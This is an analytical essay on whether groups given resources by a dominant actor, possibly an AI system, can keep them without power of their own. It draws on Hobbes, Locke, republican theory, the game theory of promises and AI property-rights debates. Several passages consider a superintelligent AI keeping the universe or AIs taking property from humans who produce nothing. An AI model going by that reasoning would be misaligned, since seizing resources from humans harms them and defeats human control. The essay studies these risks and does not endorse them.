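# Do recipients of shares granted by a dominant actor need power of their own to keep them?

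## What does it mean to hold a share that someone else could take back?

Writers on the long-run effects of advanced AI often consider a future in which one actor ends up with more power than everyone else combined. The actor might be a government, a company, a small group of people or an AI system. Some hope it would give parts of the Earth, or of the stars and galaxies that spacecraft could reach, to people whose values differ from its own. Even if it did, the recipients might not be able to count on keeping their shares, because the actor would still be strong enough to take them back.

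Suppose one actor controls all advanced AI and divides a tenth of all reachable resources equally among a hundred groups with different values. Each group then holds a thousandth of the total. The actor keeps nine tenths, which is nine hundred times as much as any one group has and nine times as much as all hundred have together. Even a thousandth is an enormous amount. MacAskill (2025), in *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests that the solar system alone could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie further out. But what stops the actor from taking the groups' shares back in year 50, or in year 5,000, if it finds another use for them?

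A *dominant actor*, or grantor, is a person, group, state or AI system that no other party could defeat or constrain at the time it gives shares away. A *recipient* is a person or group to whom it gives control of some resources, and a *granted share* is what the recipient controls because the grantor chose to hand it over. *Independent power* is the ability to prevent the grantor from taking a share back, or to ensure that it would lose more than it gained by doing so, without relying on its consent. A recipient can have independent power without being able to defeat the grantor.

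A share is *secure* if it would survive a change in what the grantor wants. If a group keeps its galaxies for 5,000 years only because the grantor never changes its mind, its share is insecure the whole time. Independent power is the obvious way to make a share secure, though it may not be the only one.

The same grantor could still be there in the year 5,000. Past rulers died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that new technology could remove all of these limits. Its example is Stalin, who could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself if he had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s or train an AI to imitate him closely. Without outside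 interference, he could then have ruled indefinitely. A ruler would not need this much control from the start. A world government confident of ten years in power could use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more.

A grantor that never dies might go on wanting to keep its promise. But if it changed its mind, the recipients would have no successor to wait for and no rival to turn to. Forethought acknowledges that a dictator could later choose to give up power, but the recipients would then face a new authority that had promised them nothing.

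Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that a dominant actor is likely to emerge. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, they point out that no entity in history has had "uncontested military and economic dominance". They see no obvious path to it if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. This is a fair objection to treating dominance as the default outcome, but it does not settle what would happen to recipients if dominance came about. Most of the relevant experience comes from the many states that have dominated their own citizens, though none has dominated the whole world.

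### Giving resources and giving power

A distinction from the study of dictatorships fits this case well. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2022) reviews research on how autocrats buy off possible challengers. It finds that most of this research defined power sharing by who received what: cabinet posts, patronage, development money or a cut of natural resource revenue. The paper argues that *power sharing* requires the ruler to share the spoils and also requires a shift of power, so that the ruler would lose something by going back on the deal. When a ruler hands over resources and would lose nothing by taking them back, the paper calls it a pure spoils transfer, or *pure transfer* for short.

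The oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula are a clear example of a pure transfer. In countries such as Saudi Arabia, citizens get lucrative public-sector jobs and in return forgo political organisation. The jobs are worth having, but they give their holders no way to stop the state from taking them away.

Goldstein and Salib explain that oil makes such a bargain easy for the state because it owns the oil and needs only a few citizens to help extract and sell it, so it can largely ignore what the others think. They contrast this with Norway, which also has a large, partly nationalised oil resource. Its government has stayed responsive, and it depends on voters and on private firms to exploit the oil. A Norwegian and a Saudi could draw the same income from oil but differ in what they could do if it stopped. The grantor in the opening case looks like an extreme version of the Gulf state,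 since AI does its work and it needs no cooperation from the recipients.

Meng and colleagues cite England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 as a case of real power sharing. New parliamentary privileges kept the Crown from financing the government without Parliament's cooperation. Budgets expired after one year, and Parliament controlled military funding, so a king who wanted to undo the settlement would have had to find the money elsewhere. This arrangement worked through institutions, but Meng and colleagues think a deal can still be self-enforcing where institutions are weak, though only if the other side has some force of its own. For example, the ruler might let a potential rival run the defence ministry or let a rebel group keep its weapons.

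This is hard to apply to a dominant actor, because autocrats mostly share power under pressure. Meng and colleagues start from the premise that no dictator is inherently secure in office, and one of their conditions for power sharing is that the challenger could credibly punish a ruler who refused. A dominant actor by definition faces no such challenger, so it would need some other reason to share.

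### Why a dominant actor might share at all

One reason is that a grantor might lose very little by its own standards when it shares. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, described exchanges between people with different values that improve the outcome by the values of each. In one example, Victoria, who is vegetarian for the animals' sake, starts giving one percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, gives up meat. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people hold common-sense ethical views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its kind of utopia while the utilitarians settled all the other accessible galaxies, and each side would get a future close to the best it could imagine. The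 majority has little use for distant galaxies, and one galaxy out of so many matters very little to the utilitarians. A dominant actor with the majority's tastes could therefore give away nearly everything and lose little that it values. This doesn't work if the grantor and the recipients all want as much as possible and want different things, because then every galaxy given away is almost entirely a loss to the grantor.

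The grantor might also doubt its own values, or see an advantage in having many owners. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate that between ten thousand and a million powerholders would give the best chance of a near-best future, though it warns that the figures depend heavily on guesses. Having more powerholders makes it more likely that at least one has the right values and acts on them. They can also argue as equals, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from yes-men. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds a gain from pooling resources. In one example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, and each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that all of them value, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Acting alone, each makes copies. If they all agree to fund the common good instead, each gets a million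 times as much of it as one galaxy could supply, which is a thousand times better by that person's own values. The result assumes that value is proportional to resources, and under some other assumptions about what people want, spreading resources more widely does not help.

### The case for central control

The main argument against a grantor letting every group arm itself and go its own way, even if many owners are better than one, is that somebody has to keep the peace. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could contain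 a great variety of groups pursuing their own ends.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve coordination problems that may defeat a world of many independent powers. He lists arms races, which are costly even when nobody fights and could end in extinction if somebody does. He also lists a race to colonise space that would use up the resources the racers wanted, and the case where one party gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm the rest or take what they have. An arms race or war between powers with advanced AI could be worse than any in history. Forethought adds extortion, in particular value-destroying threats, where one party threatens to create something another finds terrible unless the other gives in. An authority that nobody could resist would be able to forbid all of this.

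It could also do great harm. Bostrom says that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to make any of this possible. He suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies within itself partly for this reason, which is similar to the grant in the opening case.

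But by his definition, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. The same would be true of a grantor whose recipients were independent and within reach. A grantor that gives recipients galaxies and the means to hold them gives up control over who owns what. If the recipients can also use those means against the grantor, it may lose its supremacy too, and with it the ability to guarantee the peace that justified central control.

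### Weak recipients and strong recipients

The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* is blunt about the prospects of recipients who have no power of their own. It disputes the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, arguing that property always rests on somebody's power to enforce it. The Aztecs, for example, had plenty of gold, but the Spanish were militarily stronger and took it. Similarly, it argues, the head of an AI company who had made a superintelligent system loyal to himself alone would be unlikely to step down just because his board had a legal right to remove him.

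One commenter replies that property could survive. In this view, an AI that followed its developer's written rules would preserve the existing economic order, because the people writing the rules are rich and want to keep that order, and an executive who tried to rewrite the rules would have to get past colleagues, shareholders and the government. This is plausible in a world where several parties still hold each other in check, but such a world has no dominant actor. Once nobody can check the grantor, the Aztec comparison fits better, except that a grantor who chose to give something away presumably starts with more goodwill than the Spanish had.

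Even a grantor with good intentions may break its promise. Victoria and Paul ask each other once a year how they are keeping up, and either can end the deal at any time. But a group that helped a future grantor gain power in return for a galaxy has already given its help and has nothing left to withdraw. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later be free to break it and may gain by doing so. Ord notes that morality does not always help. If nothing enforces a deal and breaking it would not harm one's reputation, then under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, it is wrong to keep one's side. A grantor who sincerely wanted the best outcome could therefore take a share back with a clear conscience if it thought it had found a better use for it.

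Dependence also changes how recipients behave while they still have their shares. Forethought observes that people who rely on the goodwill of powerholders may not want to press their own values too hard. If the grantor shared to hear from people who disagree with it, granting them shares without power of their own may not achieve that.

Recipients with power of their own can defend their share. A defence minister who commands the troops, for example, can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to push him out. But he can also stage a coup when nobody has threatened him. Meng and colleagues use the term *threat-enhancing effect* for this risk that power given to defend a share can also be used to attack. They regard power that protects a share without adding to the danger as rare in practice, and they judge the overall effect on a ruler's survival to be ambiguous. How much power is enough to keep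 a deal in force, and how much leads to war, is a question for formal models.

If there are a hundred recipients, weapons that let one of them keep the grantor out could also be used against the other ninety-nine. The more recipients hold power, the more likely it is that one of them is reckless or malicious. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million would destroy a vast amount of value if they could, though it thinks it rather unlikely that anyone could do so alone. If each group counts as one person, the top of that range implies about a one percent chance that at least one of the hundred would do this if it could. A grantor worried about that risk has a reason to keep all of them weak, including the ninety-nine or more that only want to be left alone.

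## Is it really yours if a ruler can take it? Hobbes, Locke and the republicans

The case for keeping all hundred groups weak is old. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651), published as the English Civil War was ending, that people with no common power over them will fight, although they would all be better off at peace. They can promise to leave each other alone, but "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He proposes that everyone hand their strength to one person or assembly, the *sovereign*, who can then frighten them all into keeping their promises.

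Hobbes thought the sovereign also creates property. Where nobody rules, people have only what they can take and keep by force. Ownership begins when a sovereign decides who may use what and punishes anyone who ignores the decision. A subject therefore has a right to exclude other subjects from his property, but not the sovereign. Hobbes's example is William the Conqueror, from whom the English held their land after the conquest. William had set aside estates for his own use, but he and his successors still taxed everyone else's whenever they judged it necessary. On this view, each of the hundred groups would own its thousandth of the reachable universe against the other ninety-nine, but would have no claim to it against the grantor.

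The sovereign cannot fix this with a promise. If a subject accused him of breaking one, no judge would have authority over both of them, so they could settle the matter only by fighting. He could pass a law against taking land, but he could also repeal it. Putting a judge over the sovereign would make that judge the new sovereign, who would need a judge in turn, and so on without end. Anyone who proposes a guardian for the grantor's promises, including an AI guardian, has to explain where this regress stops.

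Hobbes also warned sovereigns against giving real power away, because he thought the powers of government work only together. Without the army, a ruler's courts cannot enforce their judgments, and without taxation, the ruler cannot pay an army. He thought England had gone to war because people came to believe that King, Lords and Commons each held part of the sovereignty.

Hobbes warned kings against accepting limits on their power in the hope of dropping them later, because taking power back looks like an injustice and foreign rivals are glad to help the injured party. William the Conqueror had freed the clergy from royal authority, and when Henry II quarrelled with Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Pope took Becket's side. William Rufus had strengthened the barons in return for their help in taking the throne, and the French later backed their rebellion against King John.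 These grants were hard to take back because outside powers supported the people who held them. Recipients of shares from a dominant actor would have no outside power to support them.

Hobbes did allow for one kind of gift that the sovereign could not reclaim. Some ancient cities released their colonies completely and asked only for the honour and friendship that a father expects from a grown child, whereas Rome kept its colonies as provinces. A group in a distant galaxy might hope to be released in the same way, but independence would return it to the condition that Hobbes wanted government to end, in which everyone looks after their own defence. He says that no fixed number of people is enough to make a group safe, because it depends on the enemy. A good test of independent power is his standard for safety, which is that the enemy's advantage is too small to tempt it to attack.

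### Locke's reply

Nearly forty years later, Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that a sovereign of this kind would defeat the purpose of having one. People set up governments to protect their property, so they would be foolish to set up one that could take it at any time. Locke says that people don't really own something if somebody else may rightfully take it from them whenever they like.

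This is a claim about rights, and a grantor could satisfy it with a document declaring that the shares belong to the recipients forever and that the grantor has no right to them. But Locke was worried about power too. He says that even if good laws settle which property belongs to which subject, a subject's property is insecure if the person in command can take it as he pleases.

Locke thought that even absolute power is limited by its purpose. In his example, a general can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon and can hang him for deserting, but cannot take a farthing of his money, because taking it would do nothing for the army's safety. This is less reassuring than Locke makes it sound, because a general who stole from his soldiers would have to answer to a government and its courts, whereas a dominant actor would answer to nobody.

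Locke's main objection to absolute rule is that people who accept it out of fear of their neighbours disarm themselves and arm the ruler. He thinks a person is much worse off facing one man who commands 100,000 others than facing 100,000 separate men, since the commander's intentions are no better than anybody else's and his force is 100,000 times greater. In the *Two Treatises of Government*, he describes such people as guarding against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

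Locke knew that absolute rulers often keep the peace among their subjects, but he compared them to a farmer who stops his animals from hurting one another because they work for him. He also accepted that people might do well for a time under one good and trusted man. Under successors "of another stamp", however, people did not feel safe again until they had given lawmaking to an assembly. He trusted assemblies most when their members went home afterwards and lived under the laws they had made, because a monarch or a permanent assembly tends to develop interests of its own. A grantor that never leaves office would have no bad successor, but it would have unlimited time to develop such interests.

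Hobbes's answer to the lion was that the worst people suffer under any government is hardly noticeable next to the miseries of civil war. So he and Locke disagree partly about a factual question, how much damage rulers do compared with neighbours. The history of kings cannot settle this for a future in which a neighbour might be able to destroy a planet.

### The kindly master

Locke feared what an absolute ruler would do to people. The modern philosophers known as republicans, who take their inspiration from Rome and its later admirers, object to living at a ruler's mercy even if he never does any harm. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces this idea to Roman thinking about slavery. A Roman slave whose master let him do almost anything was still a slave, because he had no legally secure independence. Pettit has done more than anyone to turn this idea into a theory of freedom,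 which he calls *non-domination*. People are free, by his definition, to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*).

The rival view is that people are free when nobody interferes with them. The encyclopedia describes a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and please him, and so suffers less interference every year. On the rival view he is becoming freer, which seems wrong. It seems equally wrong to call a colony free because its empire mostly ignores it. Joseph Priestley made this point about the lightly governed American colonies in 1769, arguing that if the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last.

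Power is arbitrary in this sense when nothing but the holder's own will controls it. Republicans disagree about what kind of control is enough. Some would accept publicly known rules that reliably constrain the powerful, while others think the people affected must have that control, directly or indirectly. A grantor reliably bound by strict rules that it wrote alone might satisfy the first group but not the second.

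For Pettit, goodwill does not count as control, and he would say the same of a sincere moral conviction, because a person who thinks it wrong to interfere may still do it out of weakness or malice. He does accept that an inner obstacle can count if it makes a person unable to interfere, as a phobia can. A grantor that had made itself unable to take shares back might therefore not dominate anyone, if it could really do this and others could check that it had.

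There are two objections to depending on a kindly master, and they are easily confused. One is that dependence makes a holding insecure, since the master may change his mind or sell the slave to someone worse. The other is that dependence is bad in itself, even if the master never changes his mind. Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that only the first objection is real and that non-domination is an obscure name for being safe from interference. Republicans answer that a slave with an exceptionally kind master may be quite safe from interference and still be subject to the master's will.

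What is bad about having a master who will never do any harm? Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, suggest an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without reason to fear them or defer to them. A slave with a kindly master fails it, because he has to keep the master kind. Niko Kolodny, whose challenge Pettit takes up in his 2026 paper, thinks the real evil is being someone's inferior, and that philosophers should instead aim at a world without subordination. Others point out that children depend completely on their parents, and hardly anyone wants to free them from that dependence.

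The two complaints call for different remedies. If the only problem is insecurity, anything that makes a reversal unlikely enough will solve it, including a grantor whose values really are permanently fixed. If dependence is bad in itself, the recipients need some control even over a kind grantor. I would be wary of resting the case for arming recipients on the second complaint alone, because we can't use it to judge how much risk of war is worth accepting to get rid of a master who does no harm.

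### Can a people check its ruler without dominating each other?

In Pettit's theory, the state protects individuals from each other, and the people protect individuals from the state by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this cannot succeed, because a people strong enough to restrain a state is strong enough to overpower any one person.

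Simpson asks the reader to imagine a slave with three masters. None of them can overpower him alone, but any two can. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave depends on both of them staying kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated even if all three are kind, since only the masters' own wishes hold them back, and Pettit has already said that goodwill is not enough. The slave would still be wise to flatter them. Simpson's real example is a Dalit, someone from the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. Even if every villager has sincerely rejected caste, they could still band together against him if they changed their minds.

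So if the people cannot restrain the state, the state dominates everyone, and if they can, they dominate everyone themselves. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's self-restraint, which older republicans called civic virtue.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a crowd who could in principle act together does not yet have the power to do so. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her if they acted together. But even two who wanted to would have no power over her until each knew what the other wanted and they had a plan that both could see. In a healthy society, just asking around for an accomplice is risky.

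A people can meet the same conditions for resisting its government. It can act if everyone knows that people who protest against an abuse will get support, and if civic groups are ready to organise them. Lovett and Pettit argue that the habits that make this possible also make it harder to gang up on an individual, because the same public would condemn anyone who tried to recruit a mob. They admit that this may fail where a government intimidates its citizens or where citizens have stopped caring.

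This is a good answer for a large democracy but works less well for a small number of powerful parties. Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters might find it very easy to team up, so the slave has good reason to fear them. But they maintain that he is not dominated until the masters have actually acquired the ability to act together. That may save the definition, but it would do little to reassure the slave. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023), Moen judges that republican freedom might be possible, though its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

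### A ruler who needs nothing from its subjects

All of these writers had in mind rulers who depended on the people they ruled. Hobbes did not expect a sovereign to ruin his subjects, because they pay for his wars and fight in them, and no king can be rich or safe if they are poor and weak. He admitted that a monarch might take everything from one subject to enrich a favourite, but a king who did this to everybody would ruin himself. A grantor whose AI systems do all the work and fighting loses nothing when its recipients become poor. Hobbes's reason for expecting restraint then no longer applies, but his claim that property gives no protection against the sovereign is as strong as before.

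Hobbes's warning against making concessions also applies much less to a dominant actor. Kings who took back what they had granted faced revolts with foreign support, but a dominant actor would face neither. It can be very generous with resources because it could safely take them back, and for the same reason the recipients cannot rely on its generosity.

Locke's farmer makes the recipients' position look worse. The farmer keeps his animals from hurting each other because he profits from their work. A grantor that gets nothing from the hundred groups would lack this reason to protect them from one another, so even the peace among them would depend on its goodwill or on some other interest in preventing war.

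However, a grantor that needs nothing from people may still want what they have. Locke imagined a man with ten thousand acres of excellent land so deep in the interior of America that he could not sell anything he grew there. He would not bother to fence it. A grantor with no use for distant galaxies might likewise leave them alone, but one that wanted as much as possible would not.

Locke's argument about the bad bargain also applies differently here, because he was addressing people who still had their own strength and could refuse to surrender it. It is a good argument against letting a dominant actor emerge, but once one exists, the recipients have no strength to surrender and can only ask for some. If each group received weapons that could wreck a neighbour but not trouble a grantor with nine hundred times its resources, the groups would be more dangerous to each other (Locke's polecats)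 but no safer from the grantor (his lion). By Hobbes's test, weapons protect a share from the grantor only if they are enough to deter it from attacking.

Pettit's objection to the kindly master does not depend on what the master needs, so it also applies to a grantor who needs nothing. Simpson discusses the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but lives alone, foraging and meditating. This giant resembles a self-sufficient grantor even more closely than the kindly master does. Simpson grants that republican freedom would be possible, other things being equal, in a world without such giants, or in one like Lilliput where the state could protect people from them. A dominant actor is like a giant that no state can restrain. Still, if it wanted nothing, including flattery, nobody would gain by fawning on it, and one of the more degrading effects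 of dependence would disappear.

The dispute between Simpson and his critics matters only if the grantor gives its recipients real power. It could make them hold that power jointly. Simpson mentions a nuclear strike that requires three officials to turn their keys at once, so that none can launch it alone. Suppose the hundred groups had a weapon that could deter the grantor but worked only when fifty-one of them agreed. One reckless group could not use it alone, but any fifty-one could use it against the other forty-nine.

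Lovett and Pettit would look to shared norms to prevent this. The groups might well agree to oppose anyone who takes a share, since each could be the next victim. But the grantor chose them for their different values, so they may have little else in common. A hundred organised groups could also find allies much more easily than strangers around a park could, and a majority that had already agreed how to divide what it took might not worry about who would be next.

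Simpson mentions that living apart from other people is one sure way to escape their domination, but he sets it aside as unattractive, and Pettit rules it out. That seems right for a single person. But a group with a galaxy to itself could live apart from all the others and still have billions of stars and as much company as it wanted, provided the distance kept the others out.

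## When would a dominant actor keep its word without being forced to?

If distance does not keep the grantor out and the hundred groups have no means to fight, each group keeps its thousandth only as long as the grantor prefers to leave it alone. That could still be a very long time, since people keep many promises that nobody could force them to keep. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will do, gives a fairly exact account of when people have reason to keep such promises.

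The commitment problem arises because a grantor's incentives can change after it makes a promise. A grantor that promises a group a galaxy in year 0 may be better off taking it back in year 50. The group can foresee this, so it has to ignore the promise and predict what the grantor will want in year 50. Honest grantors face this problem too, because the group can't tell from a promise whether the grantor means it.

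Doubt about whether the grantor will keep its word does harm even if the grantor never takes anything, because recipients invest less in what they might lose. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, gives the example of a restaurant owner who might not clean the floors because he thinks he may lose the restaurant tomorrow. Similarly, a group that expects to lose its galaxy in year 50 is unlikely to start a project that brings no benefit until year 5,000.

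### The arithmetic of a promise

A promise can hold if breaking it costs the grantor something later. Suppose that taking the share brings a one-off gain of g, and that the grantor then loses b in every later period, for example because the recipients stop trading with it. Let d be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. If d is 0.9, something worth 10 next year counts for 9 today. The later losses add up to

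b·d + b·d² + b·d³ + … = b·d/(1 − d)

and the grantor keeps its word if this is at least g.

With g = 10 and b = 1, d/(1 − d) must be at least 10, so d must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If each period is a year, a grantor that discounts the future by less than about nine percent a year will keep its promise. A grantor that never dies and plans for millions of years should easily meet this condition.

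But this treats the gain as a single payment, like the money in a stolen cash box. A galaxy goes on supplying matter and energy for billions of years, and whoever seizes it gets all of that. If the seized share pays s in every period, starting now, the gain is s + s·d + s·d² + …, which comes to s/(1 − d). The grantor then keeps its word only if b·d/(1 − d) is at least s/(1 − d), which simplifies to

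d·b ≥ s.

Since d cannot be more than 1, b has to be at least as large as s. If the share would yield 10 a year and the recipients' trade is worth 1, the grantor gains by taking the share, however patient it is. If their trade is worth 12, a d of about 0.83 is enough for them to keep it. A more patient grantor cares more about the trade it would lose, but also more about what the galaxy would go on producing. A one-time burden, such as the trouble of moving in, might deter an impatient grantor, but a patient one can weigh it against millions of years of output.

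So a recipient without power of its own is safe only if the dominant actor would gain little by taking the share back, or would lose a lot, year after year, by doing so.

### Goodwill, and shares too cheap to take back

How much the grantor would gain by taking back a share depends on what it wants. A grantor that values pluralism for its own sake would lose something by doing so, and its gain, s, could therefore be less than zero. It would then have no temptation to break its word, even if the recipients had nothing to offer. This safeguard is more complete than any other while it lasts, but it can end if the grantor's values change or another actor replaces it.

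Even weak goodwill might be enough for the grantor to keep its word if the shares are small compared with its own. *Dos Capital*, a blog post about who will own the wealth that advanced AI creates, argues that people with no useful labour and no other leverage can survive only on their own capital or on charity. But it adds that a very small tax could keep everybody in great comfort, because total wealth would be so large. The hundred groups' shares are also small. By taking back one group's share, the grantor would go from 90 percent of all resources to 90.1 percent, and a grantor that already has most of what it wants might not think this worth breaking a promise for.

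*On Owning Galaxies* asks readers to imagine being a superintelligent AI that can either keep the universe or give it to the less intelligent species that built the AI and do whatever that species asks. It is hard to see why such an AI would hand everything over. But a grantor that gives away a tenth and stays in charge sacrifices much less, so the thought experiment is less informative about granted shares than about total surrender.

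A grantor that wants as much as possible gives up something it values with any share, so to keep its word it would have to care at least as much about the recipients or about keeping its word. A share that a grantor has little use for now may also become more valuable to it later. Locke's landowner would have had a reason to fence his remote ten thousand acres once there was a road to them. Similarly, a grantor might ignore distant galaxies for ages and then want them when it runs out of nearer ones, even if its values haven't changed.

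A kind actor might also redistribute the shares. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth it found. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on whether present economic arrangements could outlast advanced AI, describes superintelligences that rule like benevolent gods and might level out inequality at once, or let the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two so that they don't feel robbed. The essay expresses little optimism that this will happen, since AI companies would first have to tell their systems to use their own moral judgment. A grantor that divided the universe because it wanted different values to flourish has more reason to leave the shares alone than one that inherited a list of shareholders, though it too might later decide that another division would be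 fairer.

### Would anybody's title survive?

The same disagreement appears in a wider argument over whether today's property titles will mean anything once AI systems are far more capable than people. *Dos Capital* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who compares relying on these titles to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. *On Owning Galaxies* describes property rights as entries in government databases that people already routinely ignore. It also suggests that an AI that respected property in name could find a legally binding way to get people to sign theirs away. If there were many AIs, they might respect each other's property because that takes fewer resources than war, but not respect humans' property, just as people don't recognize a dog's claim to a tree it has marked.

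The blogger Scott Alexander's defense of property relies on rich insiders to keep the existing order in place. He compares a takeover by the head of an AI company to a hospital's chief executive trying to get the staff to poison the one percent of patients he dislikes. Another commenter answers that a whole company might still turn its AI against everyone else, and that companies have done very bad things when they could get away with it. The two disagree about who will hold power, but on either view property titles survive only if the powerful find them useful.

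In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own things, so that they would have a stake in property law and hesitate to rob humans. He argues that this could protect people who produce nothing, could not win a war and are not especially loved.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where property other than federal land is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that they care about Alaskans, but he thinks they refrain mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next. People who fear for their property stop working and investing, so there would soon be less for anyone to buy.

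He cites War Communism as evidence. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took produce from the peasants and moved towards abolishing money. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the seizures cannot explain the whole collapse. Still, Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

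Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objects that Alaskans do useful work. If humans did none, AIs could take their property and reassure everyone who was still productive. Assadi replies that an AI that is useful today will probably become obsolete while still owning whatever it has saved. It would then be as vulnerable as the humans, so it has reason to oppose any rule that lets productive actors take property from unproductive ones. This argument works only if AI systems keep improving, or at least the economy keeps changing, since otherwise the best AIs would have nothing to fear. Assadi adds that even the best AIs might hold back from taking property, because weaker AIs that felt threatened could refuse to work for the same wages.

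This is a good argument in a world of many AIs, none of which could defeat all the others. It does not apply to a dominant actor, because it relies on the fear of being next, and a dominant actor could not be next. Assadi more or less admits this. He says that a single AI that surpassed all of human civilisation would have no need to preserve the existing economy, and that no other agents would be left to draw lessons from what it did. He doubts this will happen, and puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software, the usual reason for expecting a single winner, at five to ten percent.

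### What conquerors left alone

Assadi's own counterexample is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of the skills it had brought. Europeans arrived around 1800 and, as Assadi tells it, found no authority they could negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting, took the land and removed most of the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi gives two reasons to expect humans to do better against AI: the gap between Europeans and Tasmanians was enormous, and they had never shared a system of property. But Filan suggests that AI will presumably be that far ahead of humans eventually. If so, the shared system of property would have to protect humans by itself.

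Most conquests ended less badly. *On Owning Galaxies* uses the Aztecs to show what happens to the rich and weak, but Assadi points out that their royal family joined the Spanish nobility, because this made Mexico easier to run. He also describes how the Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants of China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The taxes were worth more than the pasture, so in the terms used above, b was larger than s. These cases are encouraging for recipients whom the grantor needs, but they are little evidence about recipients it doesn't need.

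The Cherokees' history shows that an actor may break a promise even when doing so harms its own interests. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, give up most of their land and keep the rest within borders that the United States would recognise. The Cherokees took up modern farming, but white settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even by the standards of American self-interest, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and the wars against them became more costly. But the settlers who got the land bore only part of the cost of those wars. A single grantor would bear all the losses that its broken promises brought on its own side, so it might be more reliable than a republic in this respect, though it would still need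 some reason to care whether anybody trusted it.

### One share or all of them

Groups that are helpless alone can protect each other without weapons if they all stop trading with a grantor that takes any one group's share. Suppose there are a hundred groups, each group's trade is worth 1 to the grantor in every period, and taking a group's share would yield 10. If the grantor takes one share and only that group stops trading, it gains 10 and loses 1 per period. If all hundred stop, it gains 10 and loses 100 per period, which would make even a very impatient grantor hesitate.

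But if the grantor takes all hundred shares at once, it gains 1,000 and still loses only 100. So a boycott can prevent the grantor from taking the shares one at a time, but not all at once.

The others also can't start a boycott until they learn that the grantor has broken its promise. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that nearby galaxies may not learn of a conquest for millions of years. If a boycott starts only after T years, the condition for keeping the promise becomes dᵀ·b ≥ s. Suppose the grantor discounts the future by one part in a million each year and news of the seizure takes two million years to arrive. Then dᵀ is about 0.14, so the lost trade (b) would have to be worth more than seven times what the seized galaxy yields (s). Only a grantor that did not discount at all would be unaffected by the delay.

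### Recipients with something to sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a formal model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to show how trade might keep the peace between humans and AI systems with different goals. At the start, each side can attack or leave the other alone, with the following payoffs.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
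| **Humans leave AIs alone** | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Humans might promise AIs the right not to be deleted or have their goals changed. Salib and Goldstein doubt that the AIs would believe them, because humans would lose whatever such rights give the AIs. The more generous the rights are, the more humans would gain by withdrawing them. A pure transfer of galaxies has the same weakness. A contract not to attack would not work either, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue.

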